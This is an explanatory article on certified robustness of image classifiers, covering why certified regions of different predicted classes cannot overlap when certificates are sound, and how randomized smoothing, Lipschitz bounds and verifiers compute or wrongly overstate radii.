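# Can certified robustness regions of different classes overlap in neural network classifiers?

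## What is a certified region, and when do two of them conflict?

Certified robustness research seeks mathematical guarantees about how a classifier behaves when someone alters its input slightly. Each guarantee, called a certificate, is that the classifier gives the same answer at a particular input and everywhere in some region around it. Most of this research concerns neural networks that recognise images, because small, deliberate changes to an image can make these networks fail badly.

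Certification methods usually handle one input at a time, without comparing the region around one input with the region around another, so two regions may overlap. This doesn't matter if the classifier assigned both inputs to the same class, but if it assigned them to different classes, every point in the overlap is guaranteed two incompatible predictions.

### Images, classes and adversarial examples

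A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour picture. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in *d*-dimensional space. A classifier is a function that assigns one class from a fixed set to every point in that space, including points that would look like grey fog to a person. A neural network typically computes a confidence score for each class and returns the class with the highest score, as described in the survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020). The decision boundary is the surface where the assigned class changes.

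Three public collections of labelled images recur in the experiments. MNIST (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*) holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each, in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. The version of ImageNet in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) assumes ImageNet photographs of 196,608 numbers each.

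An adversarial example is an input that lies very close to an ordinary one but that the network classifies differently. The change is often too small for a person to see. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the discovery to two independent groups, led by Biggio and Szegedy. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Szegedy's group gave the first systematic account and found that the same altered images often fool networks with a different design or different training data. Brau and colleagues note that such inputs take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance. They occur even when the network's original answer was clear. Súkeník and colleagues mention a well-known physical case, a sticker on a traffic sign that could confuse a self-driving car.

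Researchers proposed many defences, and stronger attacks later broke a good number of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that surviving a test shows only that one particular attack failed to break the defence. A certificate is meant to cover every point in a region, whether or not an attacker has tried it.

### Distance between images

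Defining a region around an image requires a way to measure the distance between two images. The common measures all start by subtracting one image from the other, number by number. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the differences. The ℓ2 norm squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root, which gives straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm takes the size of the largest difference. A ball of radius *r* is the set of all points within distance *r* of a centre, and its shape depends on the norm. Li and colleagues note that in two dimensions it is a diamond for ℓ1, a circle for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞.

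Researchers usually rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 on this scale could mean that one pixel value has changed by 255 steps, or that 1,000 of them have changed by 8 steps each. The single large change also has length 1 in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but the 1,000 small changes have length about 31 in ℓ1 and about 0.03 in ℓ∞. A radius is therefore meaningless without its norm. Much of the research on overlapping regions uses ℓ2.

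None of the three norms measures how much a change alters a picture's meaning. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves its subject recognizable but changes many pixels at once, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that guarantees in these norms are unlikely to cover such a change.

### Certificates, radii and abstention

Brau and colleagues call a classifier *f* robust at an input *x* with radius *r* if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ whose distance from *x* is at most *r*. A certificate is a computed guarantee that this condition holds. The certified region is the set of inputs that the certificate covers, and when that set is a ball, *r* is the certified radius.

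A linear classifier with two classes gives one answer where *w*·*x* + *b* is positive and the other where it is negative. Its decision boundary is therefore flat, and the ℓ2 distance from *x* to the boundary is |*w*·*x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖. For example, if *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = −5, the origin is at distance 5/5 = 1 from the boundary, so every point less than 1 away from the origin gets the same class as the origin.

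Deep networks have curved, complicated boundaries, and nobody has a comparable formula for them. *MACER* (2020), a paper on training networks to have larger radii, therefore distinguishes the robust radius from the certified radius. The robust radius is the radius of the largest ball around the input in which the network's answer stays the same, and it is very hard to compute for a deep network. The certified radius is a lower bound on it. If the answer first changes at distance 0.5, a certificate of 0.3 is valid but smaller than it could be, and a certificate of 0.6 is false.

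A certification method is sound if its certificates are always true of the classifier actually in use. A proof about an idealised classifier or an idealised calculation may not hold for that classifier. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), which studies attacks that exploit rounding in computer arithmetic, distinguishes the radius that the theory supports from the radius that a program returns, which is the only one users see.

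A sound method may abstain, returning no certificate, when it cannot establish a guarantee. Brau and colleagues call this answer "unknown". Abstention is weak evidence of danger because many methods are conservative and, as Cohen and colleagues explain, sometimes decline to certify an input even though no adversarial example exists nearby. Li and colleagues call a method "complete" only if an adversarial example exists whenever it abstains. Randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over many noisy copies of it, estimates the vote by sampling, so each certificate has a small accepted chance of being false, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.001 in most of their experiments.

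A method that always abstains is sound but useless, so researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and 50 of those 80 have a certified radius of 0.5 or more, its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 50%. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 2.0, their best figure was 19%. Each test image is assessed separately, so an overlap between two certified regions doesn't affect the score.

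A certificate establishes that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues write that if a network is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. All its certificates would be true, but its accuracy would be poor. They add that an adversarial example can also receive a certificate, and the certified radius may then describe the distance from the wrong answer back to the right one.

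### From overlap to conflict

Two certified regions conflict when they overlap and their centres have different predicted classes. For example, suppose the inputs are points on a line, and a classifier predicts "cat" at 0 and "dog" at 1. If a certification method returns a radius of 0.6 for each input, the cat region runs from −0.6 to 0.6 and the dog region runs from 0.4 to 1.6. Both regions contain 0.5, where one certificate guarantees "cat" and the other guarantees "dog". A fixed classifier gives a single answer at 0.5, so at least one of the certificates is false. If the radius were 0.4 for each input, the cat region would end at 0.4 and the dog region would start at 0.6, so the prediction could change between them without violating either certificate.

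Real images have thousands of dimensions, but the same arithmetic applies. Two balls in the same norm overlap exactly when the distance between their centres is no greater than the sum of their radii (counting the edges as part of the balls). If they overlap, at least one shared point lies on the straight line between the centres. For two photographs, a point on that line is a blend, such as 60% of one picture and 40% of the other. A shared blend may not resemble any natural image, but both certificates still apply to it because each covers every point in its ball.

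In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) distinguish three ways certified regions can overlap. The line is a convenient place to test them.

Overlapping regions don't conflict when both inputs have the same predicted class. If the classifier had predicted "cat" at both 0 and 1, both certificates would guarantee "cat" at 0.5 and everywhere else in the overlap. Such overlaps are expected wherever a dataset contains near-duplicates.

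A region may instead contain the centre of a region of another class. Suppose the cat input has a radius of 1.2 and the dog input a radius of 0.3. The cat region now includes the point 1, where the classifier has already predicted "dog". The dog input is a counterexample to the cat certificate, so we know that certificate is false without running the classifier again. The dog certificate may well be true. If its radius also exceeded 1, each region would contain the other's centre and both certificates would be false.

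In the remaining case, regions of different classes cross while each centre stays outside the other region, as happens with the original radii of 0.6. The two known predictions do not show which certificate is false, so someone has to evaluate the classifier inside the overlap. A prediction of "cat" at 0.5 would refute the dog certificate, "dog" would refute the cat certificate, and any other class, such as "horse", would refute both. This case is also easier to miss. A check that only looks for test images inside the region of a differently classified image would pass the pair at 0 and 1, although their certificates cannot both be true. To catch a crossing, the check has to compare the distance between the centres with the sum of the radii.

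The predicted classes, not the true labels, determine whether overlapping certified regions conflict. Suppose a classifier labels one photograph of a cat correctly and mistakes another for a dog. If their certified regions overlap, they conflict, even though both photographs show cats. If the classifier instead mistakes a photograph of a dog for a cat, its region can overlap that of a correctly labelled cat without conflict, because both certificates guarantee "cat". A search for conflicts must also include misclassified images, even though they don't count towards certified accuracy. Alfarra and colleagues note that the radius formula in randomized smoothing holds whatever class the classifier predicts, so misclassified images have certified regions too.

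A certificate can be false without conflicting with another certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a certificate is false if any input in its region receives a different label, even if that input has no certificate of its own. Suppose the input 0 is certified as "cat" with radius 0.6, but the classifier labels 0.55 "dog" and the certification method abstains there. The cat certificate is false because its region contains 0.55, but there is no certified dog region for it to overlap.

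## Can regions of different classes overlap if every certificate is valid?

No, two regions of different classes cannot share any point if every certificate is valid for the same fixed classifier. This holds regardless of how the classifier works.

Suppose a classifier *f* predicts "cat" at *x*₁ and "dog" at *x*₂, and both inputs have valid certificates. If some point *z* were in both certified regions, the certificate at *x*₁ would guarantee that *f*(*z*) is "cat", and the certificate at *x*₂ would guarantee that it is "dog". But *f* assigns only one class to each input, so the two regions cannot overlap.

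The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the regions, the norm or the number of dimensions, and it applies to lookup tables as well as neural networks. A classifier assigns each input exactly one class, so no input is labeled both cat and dog. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), a paper on removing particular skills from networks, proves that a region is certifiable for a property exactly when the property holds at every point in it. A valid cat region therefore contains only inputs that the classifier labels cat, so it can't overlap a valid dog region.

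### The radii must fit within the distance

When the regions are balls in the same norm, the proof limits their radii. Let *D* be the distance between two inputs with different predicted classes, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be their certified radii. If both certificates are valid, then

*r*₁ + *r*₂ < *D*.

If the radii added up to *D* or more, the balls would overlap, because the point a fraction *r*₁/(*r*₁ + *r*₂) of the way from *x*₁ to *x*₂ would lie in both. The proof rules this out. (If the certificates leave out the edges of the balls, the radii may add up to exactly *D*, but no more.)

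For example, if the two images are 3 apart and the cat image has a certified radius of 1.8, the dog image's radius must be less than 1.2. Whatever the two radii are, at least one must be below 1.5. A better certification method cannot remove this limit, because the classifier has to change its answer somewhere between the two images.

When checking whether two regions overlap by comparing the sum of their radii with the distance between their centers, the radii and the distance must all use the same norm. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.1 in each of their 3,072 numbers. Their ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 and their ℓ2 distance is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. Suppose also that the first image has an ℓ2 radius of 5 and the second has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. The radii add up to 5.03, which is less than the ℓ2 distance, but the regions still overlap. The point 90% of the way from the first image to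 the second is in both, since it is about 4.99 from the first in ℓ2 and 0.01 from the second in ℓ∞. If the two images have different predicted classes, at least one certificate is false.

### When a premise fails

The proof needs a single fixed classifier, and it needs certificates that are sound for that same classifier.

Suppose a company certifies the point 0 as "cat" using a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0.7. It then installs an update that switches at 0.3 and certifies the point 1 as "dog". Each certificate has a radius of 0.6 and is true of the version that produced it, but the regions overlap between 0.4 and 0.6. The cat certificate applies to a classifier that is no longer in use, and the new one classifies the overlap as "dog". Per-input noise and cascades can cause a similar mismatch without an update, because the certificate may apply to a different classifier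 from the one that makes the prediction.

A single trained network can behave as more than one classifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that verification research studies a theoretical network that calculates with real numbers, but deployed networks almost always use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 is 1. The order can vary with the computing environment, so a proof about the theoretical network may not hold for the deployed one. The paper warns that an attacker could build a network that behaves badly only in certain environments.

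If the classifier stays fixed but the certificates are unsound, some radius is too large, often because of a programming error. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, which are programs that try to prove properties of networks. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Those eight include verifiers that reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one, so the count may overstate how many issued false certificates. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one answer counted as wrong and solved 3,164 problems in the main track.

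Verifiers in the competition have also contradicted each other when neither was wrong. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that exceeded a problem's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one verifier could therefore prove a property in the stated region while another found a counterexample just outside it, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the counterexample to lie inside the original region.

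In randomized smoothing, each certificate has a failure probability (α), the accepted chance that sampling error makes it false. If α is 0.001, the chance that a given pair includes a false certificate is at most 0.002, and 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones on average. A conflict between two certificates still proves that at least one of them is false, but a single conflict among thousands of certificates may be within the stated error rate.

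### What a conflict costs the user

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the standard way to use certificates. The user runs the certification method on each input, which an attacker may already have altered. If the method returns a certificate, the user relies on the prediction, and otherwise the user abstains. Abstaining requires extra work, such as asking a person to look at the image, but it also prompts caution, and a false certificate removes that prompt.

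Suppose a road-sign classifier predicts "stop" at 0 and "speed limit" at 1, each with a certified radius of 0.6, and predicts "speed limit" at 0.5. The stop-sign certificate is invalid, because it guarantees that no change of up to 0.6 can alter the prediction, but a change of 0.5 does. An engineer who trusted it would have no reason to add a second check for changes of that size. If the certified radius had been 0.4, or if there had been no certificate, the engineer would have known that a change of 0.5 wasn't covered.

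Conflicts also inflate published scores. If both signs are correctly labelled, both count towards certified accuracy at a radius of 0.6, so the score on these two inputs is 100%. At least one of the certificates is false, so at most 50% of the inputs are actually robust at that radius.

### Why a clean check doesn't prove soundness

If regions of different classes overlap, at least one certificate is false, but certificates can also be false when no regions overlap. For example, a test set could have three points on a line, at 0, 2 and 4, which the classifier labels "cat", "dog" and "cat". If the certification method gives each point a radius of 0.9, the regions run from −0.9 to 0.9, from 1.1 to 2.9 and from 3.1 to 4.9, so none of them overlap.

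Suppose the classifier predicts "dog" everywhere between 0.7 and 3.3. The input 0.8 lies in the first cat region and 3.2 lies in the other, but the classifier predicts "dog" for both, so two of the three certificates are false. The check finds no conflict because the test set contains neither input.

Adding 0.8 to the test set might still not produce a conflict. If the method certifies 0.8 as "dog" with any radius, the new region conflicts with the cat region around 0, but if it abstains, there is no new region to compare. The dog prediction at 0.8 disproves the cat certificate in both cases, so a thorough check should look for overlaps between regions and for uncertified inputs inside a certified region that are predicted as a different class.

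Finding no overlap between certified regions of different classes would prove soundness only if the check covered every possible input and the method never abstained. The region of any false certificate contains some input *z* with a different predicted class. If *z* were also certified, its own region would contain *z* too, so the two regions would overlap. But there are about 10^7,398 possible CIFAR-10 images, even with each image's 3,072 numbers limited to 256 values, so a test set of 10,000 covers almost none of them.

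Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test problems that reveals this gap between clean checks and soundness in real software. They trained 26 small networks on random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers each. Each input had an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 or 0.5 around it, and they redrew the inputs until no two balls intersected. They planted a counterexample near the edge inside half of the balls by training the network to give a different answer there. They also trained the networks to resist attacks elsewhere, and kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. This left 206 balls that no sound verifier could certify.

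Three of the four verifiers they tested, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou, certified some of these balls anyway. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN certified all nine balls in one mode and six in another. Checking the certified regions for overlap would not have exposed these errors, because the balls were disjoint. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to a shared software library that mishandled average pooling, an operation that replaces each small window of values with its average. The library treated the step from one window to the next as always equal to the window's width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it wasn't. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

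Agreement between verifiers can mislead in the same way. Zhou and colleagues recall that, at the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in one set. No other entrant found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an outside solver.

### When overlap is useful

Overlapping regions of the same class can be combined into a larger certified region, because the union of two valid cat regions is also a valid cat region. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* states the general rule that any regions certified for the same property can be joined without a new proof.

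*Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule to enlarge certified radii in randomized smoothing. If two valid regions share a point, their centres must have the same class, so a large region around a nearby input can be used to extend the region around the original one. Suppose *x*₁ has a certified radius of 0.5, and an input *x*₂ at a distance of 0.2 has the same class and a radius of 0.9. Every point within 0.7 of *x*₁ is within 0.9 of *x*₂, so the certified radius of *x*₁ can increase to 0.7. In general, the new radius is *r*₂ − *d*, where *r*₂ is the radius of *x*₂ and *d* is the distance between the two inputs. The method searches near *x*₁ for the input that makes this difference largest.

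A third input can help if it lies on the opposite side of *x*₁. In the same example, suppose *x*₃ is also 0.2 away from *x*₁ and also has a radius of 0.9. The closest points to *x*₁ outside both large balls lie where their surfaces cross, at a distance of √(0.9² − 0.2²), or about 0.88. Another ball would have to cover that entire crossing to improve the result. In a plane the crossing is two points, but in three dimensions it is a circle, and Cullen and colleagues argue that the number of extra balls needed grows exponentially with the dimension. They therefore stop at three inputs. They also improve the result slightly by using the limits on pixel values, which must lie between 0 and 1, so no adversarial image can lie in a part of a ball outside that range.

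On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet with smaller pictures, the method enlarged more than 80% of the certified radii, by about 5% on average. On MNIST with noise levels below 0.5, it could not enlarge most of them. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with the MACER method, the paper's conclusion reports a gain of 4 percentage points in the share of inputs certified at a given radius, but its abstract gives the same figure as the gain in the radius itself. The search is slower than standard certification, which took 0.12 seconds for one Tiny ImageNet picture. Searching with one extra ball took 1.13 to 2.87 seconds, and searching with two took 5.61 to 7.95 seconds.

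In randomized smoothing with one noise level and exactly known vote shares, a single extra ball cannot increase an input's certified radius *r*₁. The certified radius cannot grow faster than the distance travelled, so an input at distance *d* has a radius of at most *r*₁ + *d*, and subtracting *d* leaves at most *r*₁. Any gain from the extra ball must therefore come from estimating the votes by sampling. The experiments drew 1,000 or 1,500 noisy copies per input, and the radius formula errs on the low side to allow for sampling error. A search can recover some of the lost radius by finding a neighbouring input whose sample happens to be more favourable. But keeping the largest of many estimates also makes the chosen radius more likely to be too large, unless the method requires a higher confidence level for each estimate.

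If the original certificates are valid, the enlarged ones are too, and they cannot create new conflicts, because every point that an enlarged ball adds was already in a certified region of the same class.

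## How do certification methods bound the region, and how can the bound be wrong?

The two main families of certification methods compute lower bounds on the robust radius differently. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from votes on noisy copies of an image and derives the bound from the winning class's share of the vote. Deterministic methods use the network's weights to bound how much its scores can change when the input changes. Both approaches rest on proofs, but sampling error and rounding error can make the computed radius larger than the true one.

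### Randomized smoothing at one noise level

Randomized smoothing starts with a base classifier *f*, which is an ordinary network. Noise ε changes every number in the image *x* by an independent random amount, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the class that *f* gives most often to noisy copies of *x*:

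*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the largest probability P(*f*(*x* + ε) = *c*).

The noise is much larger than the changes the certificate covers. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the noise typically has an ℓ2 length of about 0.5 × √3,072, or 28, while certified radii are usually below 2. A network trained only on clean images would classify images with this much noise badly, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy images.

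Let *p*A be the probability of the most frequent class, A, and *p*B the probability of the runner-up, B. Cohen and colleagues prove that *g* returns A at every point closer to *x* than

*R* = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)),

measured in ℓ2. Here Φ(*t*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function, which turns a probability back into a value of *t*. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33.

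Suppose σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01. Then *R* = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. If the remaining 1% of the votes were spread over several classes and the runner-up had 0.4%, the radius would be about 1.24. When there are only two classes, or the split of the other votes is unknown, *p*B is at most 1 − *p*A, and using that value simplifies the formula to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*A).

The radius grows with the noise level if the vote shares stay the same, but more noise also hides more of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

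The formula does not depend on the base classifier's design, so it applies to networks too large for most other methods. Cohen and colleagues also show that no formula using only *p*A and *p*B can certify a larger radius, because for any change longer than *R*, some base classifier has the same two probabilities at *x* but a different smoothed prediction after the change.

### Why the smoothing radius prevents conflicts

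Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, give a short proof of the formula that also explains why regions of different classes cannot overlap. Write *p*c(*x*) for the probability that *f* assigns class *c* to a noisy copy of *x*, and define a score for each class:

*s*c(*x*) = σΦ⁻¹(*p*c(*x*)).

The proof uses the fact that moving *x* by a distance *d* changes each score by at most *d*. A function with this property is called "1-Lipschitz". More generally, a function is Lipschitz with constant *L* if moving the input by *d* changes the output by at most *L* × *d*.

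Suppose *x* moves in some direction and its cloud of noisy copies moves with it. For a given value of *p*c, the probability rises fastest if the copies that *f* assigns to class *c* are exactly those farthest ahead in that direction. The base classifier then has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. If *t* is the distance from *x* to the boundary (positive if *x* is inside, negative if outside), then *p*c(*x*) = Φ(*t*/σ) and the score is *t*. The score changes by exactly the distance moved, and no other base classifier can make it change faster.

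The radius *R* follows from this fact. If class A has the highest score at *x*, a move of length *d* lowers A's score by at most *d* and raises any other class's score by at most *d*. A's lead over that class therefore shrinks by at most 2*d*, so A stays ahead as long as *d* is less than half the lead. A's smallest lead is over the runner-up, so *R* is half of that lead.

Now suppose *g* predicts "cat" at *x*₁ with radius *R*₁ and "dog" at *x*₂ with radius *R*₂, and the two images are a distance *D* apart. At *x*₁, the cat score exceeds the dog score by at least 2*R*₁, because "dog" does no better there than the runner-up. At *x*₂, the dog score exceeds the cat score by at least 2*R*₂. Between the two images, the cat score minus the dog score must therefore fall by at least 2*R*₁ + 2*R*₂. But each score can change by at most *D*, so the difference can fall by at most 2*D*. Hence

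*R*₁ + *R*₂ ≤ *D*.

The sum can equal *D* because the theorem excludes the edges of the balls. The argument requires the same score functions, and therefore the same noise level, at both images, so it doesn't apply when the noise level varies between inputs.

The certified radii of two points with different predicted classes can reach the limit, adding up to exactly the distance between the points. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, σ = 0.5, and the base classifier switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0.7. Noisy copies of the point 0 stay below 0.7 with probability Φ(1.4), or about 0.919, so its radius is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. Noisy copies of the point 1 stay above 0.7 with probability Φ(0.6), or about 0.726, so its radius is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The radii add up to 1, the distance between the points. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any two-class linear classifier, smoothing leaves the predictions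 unchanged and the formula gives the true distance to the boundary.

### Sampling error

Nobody can compute *p*A and *p*B exactly for a neural network, because they are averages over all possible noise, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their program, CERTIFY, first classifies a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and takes the most frequent class as its guess for A. It then classifies a new batch, usually 100,000, and counts how many copies are classified as A. Reusing the first batch would tend to overestimate *p*A, because A was chosen for being the most frequent class in that batch.

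The program uses the count to compute a lower confidence bound on *p*A, a value that exceeds the true probability in at most a fraction α of runs. The standard choice, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of *p* at which a count at least this high would occur with probability α. The program then sets *p*B, the runner-up's probability, to the largest value the bound allows, which is 1 minus the bound. If the bound exceeds one half, the program returns σΦ⁻¹(bound) as the radius, and otherwise it abstains.

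Suppose class A receives 99,100 of 100,000 votes, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. Using the observed share of 99.1% would give a radius of about 1.18. The lower confidence bound is about 99.0%, which gives a radius of about 1.16.

Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. If all *n* votes go to A, the bound is the value of *p* for which *pⁿ* = α, so the largest possible radius is

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/*n*)).

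With *n* = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.99993 and the ceiling on the certified radius is about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that assigns every input the same class. At σ = 0.25, no certified radius can exceed about 0.95. Raising the ceiling takes many more samples. By the same formula, a radius of 4σ needs about 218,000 samples that all receive the same class, and a radius of 5σ needs about 24 million.

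The failure probability applies to each certificate separately. For 99.9% confidence that 10,000 certificates are all true, each can have a failure probability of 0.001/10,000, or 10⁻⁷. The chance that at least one certificate fails is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which is 0.001. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses the same rule to combine two failure probabilities, and points out that the failures don't have to be independent.

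The stricter setting reduces the radii only slightly. The ceiling on the radius falls from about 3.8σ to about 3.6σ, and the radius for the image with 99,100 votes falls from about 1.16 to about 1.15. This setting also rules out conflicts within the set with 99.9% confidence.

A false certificate caused by sampling error need not produce a conflict. In the example with a boundary at 0.7, the true radii are 0.7 for the cat point and 0.3 for the dog point. With 100,000 votes each, a typical run would return about 0.691 and 0.293, because the confidence bounds err on the low side. Suppose an unlucky sample gives the cat point a radius of 0.702. This certificate is false because it covers points just beyond 0.7 that the classifier labels "dog". But the two radii add up to 0.995, which is less than 1, so the regions don't overlap. They would overlap only if the cat radius exceeded its true value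 by more than the dog radius fell short of its own.

The statistical guarantee also needs independent votes. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a base classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards. Any certificate issued during those first million calls would be worthless. A base classifier may be random, but its answers must not depend on earlier inputs or outputs.

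Finally, the certificate describes the ideal classifier *g*, but the user sees a prediction from a sampled vote. To make that prediction, Cohen and colleagues use a second program, PREDICT, which returns the leading class if its lead is statistically significant and otherwise abstains. It returns a class other than *g*'s with probability at most α. Near the edge of a certified region, A may have barely more than half of the votes, so an attacker can make PREDICT abstain there even though the certificate still holds. With σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of unaltered ImageNet images when it used 100 votes and on 1% when it used 10,000.

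### Deterministic bounds

Deterministic methods avoid sampling error. One approach bounds how quickly the network's scores can change. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, certify inputs by relating the network's Lipschitz constant to the gap between its scores. These scores, or logits, are the numbers the network computes for each class before picking the highest. As Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, writes the bound, the certified radius is

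*R* = (logit gap) / (√2 · *L*),

where the logit gap is the top score minus the runner-up's score. The constant *L* means that moving the input by an ℓ2 distance *d* moves the whole list of scores by at most *L* × *d*. The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the top score falls and the runner-up's score rises by the same amount. If the two scores are 5 and 2 and *L* = 3, the radius is 3/(1.414 × 3), or about 0.71.

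This bound prevents certified regions of different classes from overlapping for the same reason the smoothing radius does. The cat score minus the dog score can change by at most √2 · *L* · *D* between two images a distance *D* apart, so their certified radii can add up to at most *D*.

A useful value of *L* is hard to find. A common method multiplies together the spectral norms of the layers, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. The product is a valid upper bound, but it is often far too large, because successive layers rarely stretch the same change the most. For the deep networks used as base classifiers in smoothing, Voráček and Hein put the product between about 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰. Even if *L* were only ten million, a logit gap of 10 would give a radius of less than a millionth.

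Interval bound propagation takes a different approach. It replaces each input number with a range and works out the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer. Consider a network with one input *x* and two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, 1 + *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, 1 − *x*).

The ReLU function, max(0, ·), keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the network computes *s* = 3 − *h*₁ − *h*₂ and predicts "cat" if *s* is positive and "dog" otherwise. At *x* = 0, the neurons *h*₁ and *h*₂ both equal 1, so *s* = 1 and the prediction is "cat".

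To certify a radius of 0.4, the method bounds *s* for *x* between −0.4 and 0.4. Each neuron then ranges from 0.6 to 1.4, so *s* lies between 0.2 and 1.8. Because *s* is always positive, the certificate is valid. For a radius of 0.6, each neuron ranges from 0.4 to 1.6, and the calculated range for *s* is −0.2 to 2.2. The method cannot certify this radius, although *s* equals 1 for every *x* in the region. The calculation assumes both neurons can reach 1.6 together, but *h*₁ does so only at *x* = 0.6 and *h*₂ only at *x* = −0.6.

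More advanced methods, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, track how each neuron depends on the input. In this example they could write *s* as 3 − (1 + *x*) − (1 − *x*), where *x* cancels out. Branch-and-bound methods instead split the region and check each part. For *x* between 0 and 0.6, *h*₁ ranges from 1 to 1.6 and *h*₂ from 0.4 to 1, so *s* is at least 0.4. The other half gives the same bound, so the radius of 0.6 can be certified after all.

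Exact verification considers every combination of active and inactive neurons, either directly or by giving the problem to a general-purpose solver. This network has three cases: *s* = 2 + *x* for *x* below −1, *s* = 1 between −1 and 1, and *s* = 2 − *x* above 1. The prediction changes at −2 and 2, so the true radius is 2. Interval propagation certifies only radii below 0.5. The product of layer norms gives the same limit because it bounds the slope of *s* by √2 × √2 = 2, although the true slope never exceeds 1.

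A network with *n* ReLU neurons can have as many as 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 survey of exact methods found none that had handled networks with more than about 100,000 neuron outputs. Verifiers use faster bounds to rule out most of the combinations, but *No Soundness in the Real World* notes that their solvers may contain shortcuts that break soundness.

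### Networks with a reject class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certificate into the classifier. They add a reject class, written ⊥, which the network returns when it cannot certify its answer at a chosen radius ε. Let *j* be the class with the highest score, *yᵢ* the score of class *i*, and *Kᵢ* an upper bound on how quickly that score can change. The reject score is

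*y*⊥ = the largest value of *yᵢ* + (*Kᵢ* + *Kⱼ*)ε over all classes *i* other than *j*.

The network computes the reject score *y*⊥ by adding to each other class's score the most that the top score's lead over it could shrink within distance ε, then taking the highest total. It returns class *j* only if *yⱼ* is greater than *y*⊥. Suppose the cat score is 5, the dog score is 2 and both constants are 3. With ε = 0.4, the reject score is 2 + (3 + 3) × 0.4 = 4.4, so the network returns "cat". With ε = 0.6, the reject score is 5.6, so the network rejects the input.

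Every answer other than ⊥ (rejection) has a certified radius of at least ε, so any two inputs that receive different non-⊥ answers are more than 2ε apart. A band of rejected inputs therefore separates the classes, and this guarantee covers every possible input.

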